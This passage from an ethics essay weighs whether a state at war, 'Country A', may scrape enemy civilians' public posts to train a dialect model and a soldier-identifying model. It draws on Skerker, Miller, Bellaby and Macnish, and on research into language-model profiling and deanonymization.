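Henschke and colleagues replace prospect of success with fitness for purpose, which an operation or institution has if it reliably helps people make national security decisions. Their example is an informant codenamed Curveball, whose claims helped persuade American and British officials that Iraq could manufacture weapons in mobile facilities. The test is whether the officials would have decided differently with better information. They would have, so the intelligence was not fit for the decision to invade. Henschke and colleagues accept that this test works only in hindsight, and they want failures to lead to a redesign of the institutions concerned.

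Some of what hindsight would reveal about a model can be learned before it is used. A can run Model 2 on people whose occupations its staff already know and count how many civilians it flags as soldiers, a test an agency cannot run on an informant. A reviewer could reasonably refuse to approve Model 2 for use until someone outside the development team had done the count, and could withdraw approval if the system did worse in the field than in the test.

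### Does the war model survive?

After these objections, rather little remains that is specific to war. Miller remarks that the requirements of authority, prospect of success and good consequences are so general that they might equally apply to a morally committed person setting up a franchise business.

Omand and Phythian nevertheless defend the parallel between the ethics of war and the ethics of spying in a chapter for the 2021 collection that Miller co-edited. They argue that if an ethical code can restrain the extreme violence of war, one can also restrain spying, on the legal maxim that the greater contains the less. They hold that the parallel offers the best available concepts for thinking about dilemmas, without claiming that it settles them neatly. Omand adds that officers often decide under time pressure, and that a short list of principles gives them something to apply and gives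 their overseers a standard to check them against.

The maxim is a weak reply to Miller. It supports having some limits on spying, but Miller objects that the limits designed for war don't fit spying. Omand's practical argument is better, particularly for a reviewer who has to give an answer about A's programme. The list is still usable if the reviewer replaces last resort with necessity and asks for tests instead of forecasts.

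Adam Diderichsen and Kira Vrist Rønn, whom Skerker cites among those who reject applying just war theory directly, raised an objection in 2017 that is harder to answer. Self-defence requires an aggressor, but agencies do much of their work preventively, with no specific suspicion and no aggressor in view. For this preventive work they tentatively propose a different framework, based on openness, transparency and informed consent. Training a model on a whole population in peacetime is almost purely preventive work of this kind. Their framework suits a state's dealings with its own citizens, who can read the rules and argue about them. But it is hard to see how A could obtain informed consent from 20 million enemy adults, or be open with them without telling B's army what A can read.

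Consent need not be explicit, however. Randall (2020), in *The Justification for Harm and Intelligence Ethics*, examines consent as one of three ways of overcoming the presumption against doing harm. According to Skerker, Tony Pfaff and Jeffrey Tiel argued in 2004, from a kind of social contract, that people tacitly consent to diagnostic collection, which checks whether someone is a threat. Skerker replies with the standard objection to John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher who derived the duty to obey a government from tacit consent. Nobody shows citizens the terms of the contract, and they have no meaningful way to refuse. Likewise, the woman in B who posted her brother's wedding pictures could have stayed off social media, but nobody told her that posting meant agreeing to a check by A's army.

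Skerker asks which methods people could accept both as clients of their own agencies and as targets of foreign ones. He uses this hypothetical consent only to work out the limits of duties people already have, so he doesn't need to claim that the targeted citizens actually agreed to anything. But officials in the collecting state judge what those citizens could accept, so it matters who those officials are and who checks them.

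### Authority over people who cannot vote or sue

Legitimate authority matters more in intelligence than in war. *Legitimate Authority and the Ethics of War* (Parry, 2017) describes many theorists as deeply sceptical of its independent moral significance. If a state's cause is good and its methods do little harm, who signs the order can seem a formality. But outsiders can see a war and judge its cause for themselves, while a secret training programme may have no outside judge except the body that authorises it.

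Henschke and colleagues divide authority into two parts. The first is whether the official or agency is the proper one to decide. Their example is Australia's National Measurement Institute, which wanted warrantless access to citizens' communications metadata to catch supermarkets selling underweight portions of meat. The institute had a proper public role, but it was unrelated to national security. The second is whether the decision-makers represent the people in whose name they act. An elected government can satisfy both parts without representing the foreign civilians whose data it collects.

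Omand and Phythian compare intelligence with medicine, where a patient consents to treatment after hearing the risks. An agency cannot ask its target for consent without wrecking the operation, so on their account the public consents collectively, through Parliament and outside oversight. They extend this argument to agencies' secret tests of new ways to mine data, and want Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, to examine major trials for necessity and proportionality. They cite Optic Nerve, an unsuccessful GCHQ trial that scraped still images from bulk data.

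The proposal suits A's programme well because it brings in a judge while engineers are still developing a system. If scrutiny began only when officers started using Model 2, A would already have copied the photos of 20 million adults. A's parliament can give collective consent on behalf of A's voters, but not on behalf of people in B, who did not elect it.

Domestic rules usually protect foreigners poorly. Miller observes that in liberal democracies foreigners have few protections, if any, from national security intelligence. Even criticism of this work can centre on citizens. In *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, Patel (2026) warns that using language models for it erodes rules that safeguard Americans' civil liberties, but B's adults have no such rules to protect them.

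Skerker explains that a suspect at home can hold the police to account and belongs to the community they are protecting. A foreign target probably cannot identify or sue the officers responsible, who are working for other people's safety. As a rule of thumb, Skerker says agencies should use the same tactics on foreigners who do not work for a government as they use at home, with some allowance for the difficulty of working abroad. Once an agency moves from general scanning to investigating a particular civilian, it should obtain a warrant from a neutral court, which should treat the foreigner's privacy as equal to a resident's.

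This is hard to apply to Model 2, which is used to find out who is a civilian. A's officers cannot know whether a flagged man needs the protection of a warrant until they know whether the flag is right. The cautious approach is to treat every flagged person as a civilian until other evidence confirms the match. A court that cannot hear each case might set that rule for the whole system.

Skerker grants authority to undemocratic states as long as they are "decent", a term borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls. A decent state protects its inhabitants from crime and foreign attack and keeps order in a mostly egalitarian way, even if it is illiberal. On this account, Russia, China and Iran may all conduct foreign intelligence to defend their people. An unjust state largely neglects its people and uses power for the benefit of a ruling clique, so its agents have no more standing than a gangster's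 gunmen. A state loses its authority only if its repression is so bad that the inhabitants would rationally prefer a foreign invasion.

A democracy that accepts this view cannot claim that its own scraping is legitimate merely because it holds elections. If a democracy may collect data on foreign civilians for defence, an autocracy may collect data on the democracy's civilians for the same purpose. But the permission covers defence against threats such as attack and terrorism, not the repression of peaceful opponents. GoLaxy's search for key actors among Hong Kong Twitter users would be hard to justify this way if its purpose was political control.

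Whether the target's state is just also matters. Skerker justifies catching bystanders' data while targeting someone else by appeal to a mutual arrangement, but people in an unjust state gain nothing from it because no legitimate agency works for them. Skerker compares them to hostages and holds that such collection wrongs them, although a collector might defend it as the lesser evil. If B is a tyranny, A may therefore have a stronger cause against B but less justification for collecting its civilians' data.

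### Buying what someone else collected

The discussion so far assumes that a government decides to collect the data. But Clearview AI scraped Russian social media as a business, and private companies gathered the location records that the American military later bought. In neither case did a legitimate political authority have to decide that all these people's data should be gathered for military purposes.

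Buying data can therefore bypass authorisation without anyone intending it. The company has no war to justify and needs no political authority to run a business, and the military can say that it collected nothing. The decision may go to officials who approve contracts, and who are used to asking about price and delivery, instead of to the body that approves surveillance.

The argument that a purchase needs no separate approval is weak. If purpose makes information military intelligence, as Miller holds, a military that buys data is in the same position as one that scrapes it. A better argument is that the intrusion has already happened, and if the military refuses to buy the database, the broker will keep it and sell it to somebody else. This may well reduce the harm the buyer is responsible for, but it doesn't affect who is entitled to approve the purchase. The argument also weakens each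 time the contract is renewed, because a regular customer is paying for the next round of collection.

Ukraine in March 2022 is the hardest case for a strict rule. The country was defending itself against invasion and the database already existed, so insisting on months of review would have been unreasonable. A government in that position could approve the tool for a short period and for named purposes, then arrange an independent review once the emergency eased. Such an approval would cover identifying dead soldiers, but pursuing drug dealers, a purpose Ukrainian officials added later, would need a separate one.

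Most purchases can be tested by asking whether the body that authorises A's own collection would have let A's officers gather the same data, in the same way, for the same purpose. If it would have refused, paying a company does not supply the permission. If nobody asked, A has skipped an approval it would have needed to scrape the data itself. The test also shows when A is buying more than it needs, because a broker collects whatever it can sell, with no particular threat in mind, and A may need only a small part of that.

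### Country A's order

A is at war with B, so it can name a threat more easily than a peacetime agency. If B is the aggressor, A has about as good a cause as possible. If A started the war to take B's territory, there is no just cause for either model, even if A's minister properly signed the order.

Assuming A is defending itself, a minister answerable to its parliament could approve Model 1 for the stated purpose of understanding B's dialects, once engineers had shown that narrower sources were inadequate. Model 2 needs separate approval from someone independent of the unit requesting it, and that approval must specify whether officers may use a flag to watch, detain or attack a person. A "data advantage" is too vague a purpose to justify collecting data on B's population for either model, whether A scrapes the 20 million profiles or buys them from a company.

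## Whether publishing something online makes it free for a foreign military to take

If scraping public posts wrongs nobody, it matters little who approved it. Bellaby (2024), in *The ethical problems of ‘intelligence–AI’*, describes the view that it wrongs nobody as a working assumption of agencies that use AI, and Søe and Rønn (2019), in *Is social media intelligence private?*, find that people generally see no problem in using social media for security. All three writers reject the assumption. Their arguments are much stronger against Model 2 than against Model 1, mainly because of what AI models can now infer from harmless-looking posts.

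### The case for taking it

When A's program opens a public profile in B, it bypasses no security and deceives no one. A journalist or a future employer could read the same page, and it would be odd to bar only A's soldiers from doing so. Open collection can also reduce the need for more invasive surveillance. Unit 8200 used private calls to train its model in spoken Arabic, but an army that can train a model in a dialect using public posts has less reason to intercept calls.

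Omand, Bartlett and Carl Miller (2012) made an early case for such collection in *#Intelligence*, a report for the British think tank Demos. They argued that social media should become a permanent part of intelligence work, but on a legal footing that governments had argued for in public. They called for clarity about use, storage, purpose and accountability, and proposed six ethical principles. In an interview with AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, Omand called social media a "gold mine" for governments and noted that marketing firms, police and public health departments were already analysing it. Jamie Bartlett said in a press release on Wired-GOV that security work "rests on public acceptability and understanding". That condition is hard to meet abroad, because the people who wrote the posts have no vote in the country collecting them.

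In *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (2018), the philosopher Kevin Macnish argues that people lose privacy only when somebody accesses their information, not whenever they lose control of it. He imagines leaving a diary in a café and finding it half an hour later on a stranger's table. If the stranger has kept it shut, the owner has lost control of the diary for a while but has lost no privacy. Macnish applies this to the emails and phone records that American and British agencies collected in bulk, and agrees with the agencies that they violate nobody's privacy by holding records they never open. If that is true of private emails, it should be even easier to accept for public posts. A's staff will never read more than a tiny fraction of what they copy from 20 million people.

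But Macnish also argues that losing control can do more harm than losing privacy. In another version of the story, the stranger has not opened the diary but pretends to have read it and demands money. The owner is blackmailed even though their privacy is intact. Macnish then borrows the philosopher Jonathan Wolff's way of sorting risks by who decides, who benefits and who bears the risk. When people hold their own information, they fill all three roles. Once somebody else holds it, the holder decides and benefits while the owner bears the risk, and Macnish considers this arrangement often the most troubling. A's programme has this form, since A's officials decide, A's army benefits, and people in B bear the risk.

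Macnish leaves open whether reading by software counts as access, and concedes that if it does, the agencies violated privacy on a huge scale even by their own definition. The answer probably depends on what people learn from the software's output. When A trains Model 1, software processes every post, but nobody learns anything about the woman who wrote about her brother's wedding. With Model 2, software processes the same post so that an officer can learn something about the brother. If that did not count as access, an agency could search anyone's papers by machine without violating their privacy.

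### How open the posts are

The argument that anything published online is free to take assumes that more posts are open to everyone than really are. The lawyer Edward Millett, in *Open-Source Intelligence, Armed Conflict, and the Rights to Privacy and Data Protection*, contrasts a public post on an open Facebook profile, which most people would call publicly available, with posts in a community group of 30 people or a map of someone's friends. Some analysts exclude anything that a reader needs a verified account to see, which would rule out Facebook altogether. Others treat even leaked and hacked material as technically open. A foreign military can appeal to openness only for what a stranger could see without joining a group or inventing an identity. Wedding photos raise a further difficulty, because guests may post pictures of people who had no say in publishing them.

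It is also arguable whether A deceives anyone. The legal scholars Edwards and Urquhart, whose scheme Millett uses, call collection covert when people are not fully aware of its nature, extent and purposes. By that standard A's scrape is covert even if every page was open. The standard seems too broad to settle the ethics, since it would also cover a stranger reading a blog. Still, the defense that nobody was deceived shows only that A did not lie, and people in B may have had no idea what they were allowing.

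### Whether they consented

Bellaby argues that people who post information online still have a right to control who uses it and how, and that letting some people see it does not waive that right against everyone. To waive it against an intelligence agency, they must consent, knowing how the agency will use the information, understanding what might follow for themselves and others, and being free to refuse. Bellaby rejects implied consent because the state can detain or attack people based on what it learns. Bellaby compares this standard to the one for consent in medicine and research.

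Consent must also match the use. Bellaby takes an example from the philosopher John Kleinig, in which someone lends a car without knowing that the borrower will use it to rob a bank. It would be misleading to say the owner agreed to supply a getaway car.

People can't keep full control over what they post, though. The woman in B has no right to stop strangers from remembering her pictures or telling others what they saw, but she plausibly keeps a claim against certain uses. Most people would object if a company put her photo on a billboard, even though anyone could already see it online, and using it to hunt for her brother is much worse. The car example supports this narrower claim and fits Model 2, which uses the pictures against somebody who appears in them. It fits Model 1 badly, because it is hard to identify a harm to any one person whose posts were used. The example also depends on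 the robbery being a crime. If A is defending itself against an invasion, it may be justified in using the pictures even though the woman never agreed.

Requiring informed consent for every intelligence operation is too strict, since agencies can seldom ask for it. Millett calls a version of this problem the "consent paradox", in which investigators turn to open sources mostly in places, such as war zones, where they have little chance of asking permission.

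But Bellaby probably does not mean that a lack of consent always rules out collection. The same article accepts that secrecy has an ethically important role in intelligence, and Bellaby's earlier framework allows an agency to take even intimate information if the threat is serious enough. On this reading, an agency that has consent needs no further justification, and an agency without it must still give one. This more defensible version of the argument requires A to justify taking public posts, but not to leave them alone.

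A could meet demands weaker than consent. Millett reports a proposal that people have a right to know, within reason, how others collect and use their information at each stage. A could announce in general terms that it trains translation models on open posts, and would probably lose little military advantage by doing so, since B's army will assume it anyway. Bellaby suggests telling people after a conflict how agencies used their data. Neither measure amounts to consent, because nobody can refuse, but a person in B who read the announcement could at least take down her posts.

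### What people expect

Bellaby's remaining premise is that people see their social media pages as a walled garden, visible to their peers but not to the whole of society. The evidence for this is partly indirect. Bellaby cites an October 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 71 per cent of Americans said they were concerned about how the government uses data about them, and 77 per cent did not understand what it collects. Respondents were answering questions about their own government, not about a foreign army collecting data from open pages, and people in B might worry more about their own police than about A.

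Users may also be mistaken about who can see them. Millett cites the philosopher Richard De George, who thinks people misjudge their exposure because they post from the privacy of their homes. Even if nobody gains a right by making a mistake, as a defender of scraping could argue, users are not solely to blame for this one. Millett points to privacy policies that few people read, default settings that favour publication, and platforms that change their terms unilaterally. Edwards and Urquhart likewise cite the failings of many social networks as one reason users may reasonably expect some privacy even in open posts. This idea has a counterpart in the British legal test of whether people have a low expectation of privacy.

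Søe and Rønn argue instead from people's interests, which do not depend on anyone's beliefs about a website. They hold that individuals have an interest in privacy in public spaces, including online ones. This is plausible even on a street, where anyone may see a man cross the road. Someone who follows him for a year and notes every crossing learns how he lives, and he has good reason to object. Søe and Rønn add that systematic surveillance of social media by security authorities may have a chilling effect, making people hold back what they would otherwise say.

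The strength of that effect depends on what the watcher can do to people. Responsible Data's *Social media intelligence, the wayward child of open source intelligence*, which is about police monitoring, describes social media as a "pseudo-private space" in which people expect privacy from the state. A's army usually cannot arrest anyone in B unless it occupies territory there. Bellaby notes that Israeli security forces' scraping of social media in 2017 led to the arrest of 300 Palestinians on charges related to Facebook posts. If A may come to occupy part of B, people there have as much reason to keep quiet as they would if their own police were reading their posts.

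### The terms on which information travels

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains how using information can be wrong even if the information was never secret. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theory as holding that privacy means information flows in ways appropriate to its context. Each flow has a sender, a recipient, a person it concerns, a type of information, and terms on which the information is passed on. A flow that breaks the norms of its context violates privacy.

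When A copies the wedding pictures for Model 2, the sender is still the sister and the pictures still show her brother, but the recipient changes from friends and relatives to an enemy army, and the terms change from sharing good news to locating a conscript. Training Model 1 on her captions also changes the recipient and the terms, but the engineers don't care whom the captions are about. Under the theory, both uses are therefore out of place to some degree, but copying the pictures for Model 2 is much more so.

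It is harder to say which norms hold between enemies. Soldiers know that the other side will look for them, so the brother can hardly call A's interest in him a breach of the norms of war, though his sister and the other guests can. Norms can also change. If every army scrapes public data, people may come to expect it, and objections based only on current norms would no longer hold. The interest that Søe and Rønn describe would remain, because people still need some privacy even when others get used to ignoring that need.

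### Facts that nobody published

So far the dispute has been about what people chose to post. Language models can add facts that they did not post.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) carried out the first comprehensive test of whether language models can infer personal details from online comments. They spent about 112 hours labelling 520 public Reddit profiles by hand for eight attributes, including age, income, occupation and place of birth, then gave the comments to nine language models. The best, GPT-4, matched the human label on its first guess about 85 per cent of the time. The models needed about a hundredth of the money and a 240th of the time that people did. Removing personal details with standard anonymising tools did not prevent the inferences. In one example, a commenter complained about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", and GPT-4 placed the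 writer in Melbourne, where such turns are common.

The 85 per cent figure measures agreement with careful human readers, because the researchers did not check their labels with the people who wrote the comments. They chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal attributes, and even there they could label only 1,184 of a possible 4,160. The result therefore does not show that a model can find out everything about everyone.

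*Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field, concludes that the risk is not unique to language models, which only speed up what people could already do. This is true, but the speed matters morally. Most people in B had little to fear from a determined reader because no enemy officer would have spent hours on them.

By 2026 the process was cheaper and produced fuller profiles. Chen and colleagues built a system to audit what a stranger could learn about someone, typically starting from a full name and an affiliation. It produced profiles with more than 90 per cent factual accuracy, within ten minutes and for less than three dollars each. At that price, profiling all 20 million of B's adults would cost under $60 million. The stranger in their scenario begins with sites such as Google Scholar, and would probably find much less about a retired farmer in B. Chen and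 colleagues distinguish details that a search engine can find, details that a model infers from one text, and details that emerge only when a system combines several sources. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) warns that weapons which select their own targets may rely on similar combinations of social media, commercial and military data.

Posting under a false name offers less protection than it once did. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could identify the people behind accounts that did not name them. To avoid exposing forum users who were hiding, they either removed the names and links from accounts whose owners had openly identified themselves, or split one person's posts into two sets and asked a model to match them. They also used interview transcripts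 that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing identifying details.

| Task for the model | People correctly identified | Share of its answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Name 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News by searching the web | 67 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Match 987 LinkedIn profiles with accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News | 45 per cent | 99 per cent |
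| Match Reddit users' comments in different film forums, among 9,781 people | 3 per cent | 99 per cent |
| Match 5,000 Reddit users' older comments with their newer ones, among 10,000 candidates | About a third | 99 per cent |
| Name 33 scientists from the interview transcripts | 27 per cent | 82 per cent, in the researchers' own judgement |

In the three matching tasks, an older method that didn't use language models found almost nobody. The web searches cost one to four dollars per person.

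These people were probably easier to find than most. Someone who links a forum account to a professional profile is not trying to hide, and every person in the matching tasks shown here had a matching account among the candidates. Lermen and colleagues accept that their tests may overstate how many people a model would find, but they expect the rate of wrong answers to carry over to real cases. People who write more are much easier to find. In the film task, on a looser setting that allowed one wrong answer in ten, the model found 3 per cent of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. Adding more candidates makes people only modestly harder to find. On the same setting, Lermen and colleagues project that their LinkedIn method would find about 45 per cent of people among a million candidates and 27 per cent among 100 million.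 B's population of 20 million adults falls between those two sizes.

The experiments weaken the case for taking public data more than any of the theories do. People cannot consent to an inference they did not foresee, and A cannot say that anyone was free to look at a fact that no page contained. Even Macnish's account of privacy now supports the critics, at least for uses that identify people. If an officer learns from Model 2 that a man who posts about fishing under a false name is a sergeant in a particular town, the officer has gained access to something the man kept to himself.

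Drawing conclusions about people from public data becomes objectionable because of its scale and its use. Defenders of mass collection can point out that people draw conclusions from open evidence all the time, and that a neighbour who guesses from a suntan that somebody has been on holiday does no wrong. But the neighbour does not draw every available conclusion about 20 million strangers and pass the results to an army. The objection mostly does not apply to using the data for general training, which is not meant to draw conclusions about anyone.

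### Harm to people who posted nothing

One person's consent cannot cover harm to others. Millett uses the term demographically identifiable information for combined data that lets somebody identify individuals or groups, whether or not it names them. In an example from the researcher Nathaniel Raymond, an aid organisation publishes a map of the camps that have received the most displaced people, but leaves out the location of a centre for former child soldiers. A charity then writes on its blog, without naming any child, that it helps such children in the camp with the most new arrivals. An armed group uses the map and the blog together to identify the camp, attacks it and kidnaps the children.

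*Deploying OSINT in armed conflict settings* (Millett, 2023) describes a case in eastern Ukraine where international monitors published drone footage that risked revealing an unofficial crossing in the ceasefire line. According to a former member of the monitoring mission, civilians then lost some of their access to schools, workplaces and health services.

Training data can also expose a group. Suppose most speakers of B's eastern dialect belong to a minority. Everyone who posts in the dialect helps Model 1 process it, and A could probably adapt such a model to recognise who uses it. A's soldiers might then single out easterners from their messages, including people who have never posted anything. Bellaby warns that people labelled by a system are liable to be treated according to the label, not as individuals. Even if A had the means to ask each of the dialect's speakers for consent, this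 would not solve the problem, because data from those who agreed would still expose those who refused. The monitors in Ukraine discussed some of their drone flights with community leaders, which an army at war with B could not do.

This argument can rule out too much. A printed dictionary of the dialect would carry a little of the same risk, and few people think a linguist needs a whole community's permission to write one. The danger arises when an army has a motive to sort people by their speech, so a reviewer should ask for a rule against using Model 1 that way before asking for the dialect to be left out.

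Millett argues that nobody yet understands harms of this kind well enough to regulate them properly. Following Kristin Sandvik and Raymond, Millett calls for an evidence-based "theory of harm" for open-source intelligence in armed conflict. This theory would explain how acquiring, analysing, keeping and publishing open information affects people in practice, giving states and private investigators a basis for common rules. The proposal is sensible, since reviewers now have to reason from scattered incidents, but Millett does not supply the theory.

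Many of the incidents Millett describes also involve publication. According to the former monitor, the drone footage did harm because the wrong people saw it. Elsewhere, the Taliban learned from websites and social media posts which Afghans had worked with NATO countries. A's army would keep its database to itself, so the harm would come mostly from what A did with it. A theory based on disclosures could miss that harm. A better one would have to trace how data was used in arrests and attacks, which armies seldom let outsiders examine. Even without such a theory, A's reviewers can ask who could be located using the data and what would happen to them.

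### Model 1 and Model 2

For Model 1, the fact that the posts were public does much to justify collecting them. Strangers could already read them, and the engineers are interested only in the dialect, not its speakers. The strongest remaining objection is that A makes people contribute to a war against their own country. Someone in B whose town A is shelling may reasonably resent that, even if her posts make no measurable difference. Her resentment is a reason for A to take no more than it needs and to announce the practice, but it probably does not oblige A to do without the posts. A should leave out closed groups and anything it could reach only under a false identity. It should also ensure that nobody can use Model 1 to look people up, which includes dealing with the tendency of such models to memorise some of their training text.

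The photos being public does very little to justify Model 2. Hardly anyone posted them expecting an enemy to use them to identify people, and the system produces facts that its subjects never published. Any justification has to come from the threat B poses and from who is in the photos. Soldiers who post pictures of themselves in uniform have little to complain about, but A has to search everyone else's photos to find them.

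## Whether civilians who pose no threat may be collected on

A goes through the photos of almost 20 million people who are not soldiers to find perhaps 400,000 who are. A's officers know before they start that nearly everyone they are collecting on is harmless. In combat, the principle of discrimination would forbid soldiers to attack these civilians on purpose. Intelligence agencies work under a looser version of the principle, and the reasons for loosening it apply differently to A's two models.

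### Why the rule is looser than in combat

Just war theorists use the doctrine of double effect to distinguish harm that an attacker uses as a means from harm that is only a side effect. A pilot who bombs an arms depot might foresee that the blast will kill a night watchman, but his death does not help destroy the depot, so the pilot may go ahead if the depot matters enough. A pilot who bombs the watchman's village to frighten the enemy into surrendering uses the villagers' deaths as a means, and on this view no military gain excuses that.

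An agency that searches a bulk database for terrorists deliberately collects and filters the records of innocent people, because the search cannot work without them. Miller therefore thinks it is wrong to describe these people as bystanders too. The agency uses their data as a means to its end, but could never use their deaths that way. Miller explains this difference by arguing that life matters far more than privacy, so the law more or less absolutely prohibits deliberately killing innocent people, even in war, but does not absolutely prohibit deliberately overriding their privacy, even in peacetime. For example, an officer may sometimes trick a terrorist's innocent relative into giving information, but may certainly not kill the relative.

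This explains why the ban is not absolute, but not how much data a state may collect. It also covers only the loss of privacy, not the harm to a man whom A's forces attack because of a bad match.

Miller also argues that continually reading the calls and emails of a citizen known to be innocent, on the off-chance of finding something useful, violates that citizen's rights. Miller distinguishes this from doing the same to a known terrorist. Bulk collection can look like the first practice applied to millions of people. Its defenders reply that analysts never read most of the data, so much depends on whether collecting data without reading it violates rights.

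Miller holds that governments have special duties to their own citizens, so they may perhaps apply the principle of discrimination more loosely abroad than at home. Yet Miller wants a "stringent principle of discrimination" to govern espionage against authoritarian states, whose private citizens need their privacy respected all the more because their own governments routinely violate it. The two positions are compatible if the looser rule covers a foreign government and its security agencies and the stricter one covers everybody else. Miller's suggested test for the stricter rule is whether private citizens have good reason to believe that foreign agencies seldom violate their privacy, even if those agencies routinely collect on their rulers.

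If copying a person's public posts violated her privacy, a scrape of every adult in B would fail that test. Miller allows more in wartime, when the stakes in an all-out war like the Second World War may well justify suspending enemy citizens' privacy rights until the fighting ends, though a border skirmish would not. It is also not always easy to tell who is a private citizen, and Miller acknowledges a reviewer's question about whether the Chinese technology company Huawei is private or part of the state.

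### Whether it matters that only a machine reads the data

Before Macnish argued that people lose no privacy when their data goes unread, the American judge Richard Posner wrote in 2005 that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy". Miller reports a fuller version of this argument without endorsing it. In that version, software reads the innocent majority's records, or analysts see them only in anonymous form, so nobody sees them in the sense that matters for privacy. Analysts then look at the few records that the software picks out, and their selection provides reasonable suspicion.

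Skerker (2016), in *Moral Concerns with Cyberespionage*, gives this argument its most careful foundation. On his account, an infringement of privacy has three parts:

- Someone collects a significant amount of information that the person would not ordinarily reveal to a stranger. Many trivial facts can add up to a significant amount.
- The information is attached to a particular person. Somebody who finds an unaddressed love letter in the street gains no power over its writer.
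- A human being eventually knows the information. Machines can harm people, as falling boulders can, but only people can infringe rights, because only people can limit what they do out of respect for others.

Skerker applies this to programs that search the messages of a whole region for suspicious phrases. The automatic search does not infringe anyone's privacy, and neither does an analyst who reads a flagged message without knowing who sent it. Investigators infringe privacy when they link the messages to a named person.

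Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, argues against this defence with a dilemma. If a machine understands the personal data it analyses, then something that understands the data has had access to it, which breaches privacy. If it does not, a human must complete the analysis, which also breaches privacy. The second half of the argument is weaker than Müller needs, because the human sees only the records that the machine passed on, and everyone else's remain unread.

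The first half has become more pressing now that language models can profile people from their posts. An officer who wants to know about the author of some posts gets the same help whether or not the model understands them, so it seems better to look at what the software can do. In *Privacy and Artificial Agents, or, Is Google Reading My Email?*, Chopra and White consider it irrelevant that only an artificial agent has read someone's email, and look instead at what that agent is able and empowered to do. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, likewise holds that whether a computer or a human does the scrutinising is not the most important issue.

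This standard counts against Model 2 even if nobody at A's headquarters opens the photos, because A built the model to pick people out for its forces.

Müller also argues that a program's flag does not by itself create suspicion or give sufficient legal ground for intruding on the person flagged. Programs that look for rare and dangerous people have to avoid missing them, so they also flag many others. Müller remarks that a list of more than 200,000 terrorist suspects would consist almost entirely of innocent people. *Self-determination in the age of algorithmic warfare* (Lahmann, 2025) describes SKYNET, a US National Security Agency program that searched the phone records of 55 million people in Pakistan for patterns like those of known al-Qaeda couriers. Lahmann reports a false positive rate of 0.008 per cent and about 15,000 people wrongly marked. These figures are inconsistent, since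 that rate would give 4,400 people, but either number is large compared with the handful of couriers the program was trained on. SKYNET also marked an Al Jazeera reporter as a possible courier.

### Skerker's model

Skerker has the most developed account of what an agency may do to foreigners who have done nothing wrong. Skerker argues that people share a duty to protect one another's rights, which they can fulfill reliably only through institutions such as hospitals and armies. Intelligence officers therefore have a moral duty to keep their people safe, but they may use only methods that they, their clients and their targets could all accept, since anyone might belong to any of these groups at some point in life.

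To identify those methods, an agency applies what Skerker calls the security standard, in three stages.

1. It lists the methods that are feasible for it. To locate B's artillery units, A might list satellite images, intercepted radio traffic, informants and scraped photos.
2. It keeps the methods that work best, judged by how reliable, effective, efficient and proportionate they are.
3. Among those, it chooses the one that most respects people's rights.

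The order of the stages matters because the second rules out gentle methods that hardly work, so at the third a state chooses only among effective ones. The result also depends on the state's resources and the danger it faces. Nobody can blame a poor state for lacking expensive technology, but its officers have no excuse for neglecting good practice that anyone can learn from open sources. A state in great danger may do more than a state at peace.

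Even a method that meets the standard might wrong the person it affects, so Skerker also explains how people can lose their claim against it. They can forfeit a right by acting unjustly, as a terrorist does by planning an attack over the phone. They can waive a right by choice, as a boxer does by entering the ring and soldiers arguably do by enlisting. They can also cede a right because they have a duty that conflicts with insisting on it. A tourist who has a duty to support the just institutions of the country she visits cannot object when its police do their work properly.

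Ceding carries most of the weight for ordinary civilians, because it requires no choice on their part. Skerker thinks everyone has a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones, since foreigners have rights that need protecting too. A woman in B therefore cedes something to A's agencies, though not everything. How much depends on the kind of collection:

- Diagnostic collection checks whether someone is a threat. Civilians cede their claim against it, because no agency could find new threats without it.
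- Accidental collection happens when an agency mistakes an innocent person for a threat. Civilians cede their claim against this too, but the agency must break off and purge the data once it promptly discovers the mistake.
- Collateral collection happens when an agency targets one person and foresees that it will also capture someone else, such as the other party to a phone call. The duty to support just institutions does not cover this.

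Skerker explains the exception with the example of a bodyguard who can save a client only by shooting in a way that endangers a bystander. The bystander has no duty to accept that risk. But if everyone had a bodyguard and wanted the bodyguard to act this way, everyone would have accepted the same risk in return. In the same way, people whose own agencies collect collaterally on foreigners have waived their objection to foreign agencies doing the same to them. Agencies can rely on this waiver only while they lack the technical means to capture just one side of a conversation.

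Skerker would say that a civilian owes cooperation to the people A's agencies protect, even while A's army is shelling her town, because those people have as much right to safety as she does. That is persuasive if A is defending itself. But if A's army wants the data to conquer B, its agents are no longer doing the protective work on which her duty depends, and it is hard to see what she would be ceding to them.

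### Where a random civilian falls

Skerker divides the people an agency may want to collect on into seven categories. People with no known connection to anything military fall into the third.

| Kind of person | Why an agency may collect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identified intelligence officer or member of the armed forces | Waived the right to secret operational communications by joining | Agencies may not routinely go through soldiers' private lives for leverage |
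| 2. Suspected intelligence or military agent | Diagnostic collection has given grounds for suspicion | A warrant for suspected civilian officers outside places such as embassies |
| 3. Random person caught in a dragnet | Ceded any claim against diagnostic and accidental collection | Software does the scanning, and analysts read only what it selects |
| 4. Civilian of intelligence value, such as a politician or engineer | Waived rights over work communications by taking the job | Personal data only where the person's work is important enough |
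| 5. Relative, lover, colleague or friend of any of the above | Usually none, because these people have neither waived nor forfeited anything | Deliberate collection violates their rights, except perhaps in extreme danger |
| 6. Identified member of a terrorist group or similar | Forfeited the right to secret operational communications | A warrant first |
| 7. Suspected member of such a group | Agencies must be able to investigate suspects, some of whom are innocent | Safeguards like those for suspects at home |

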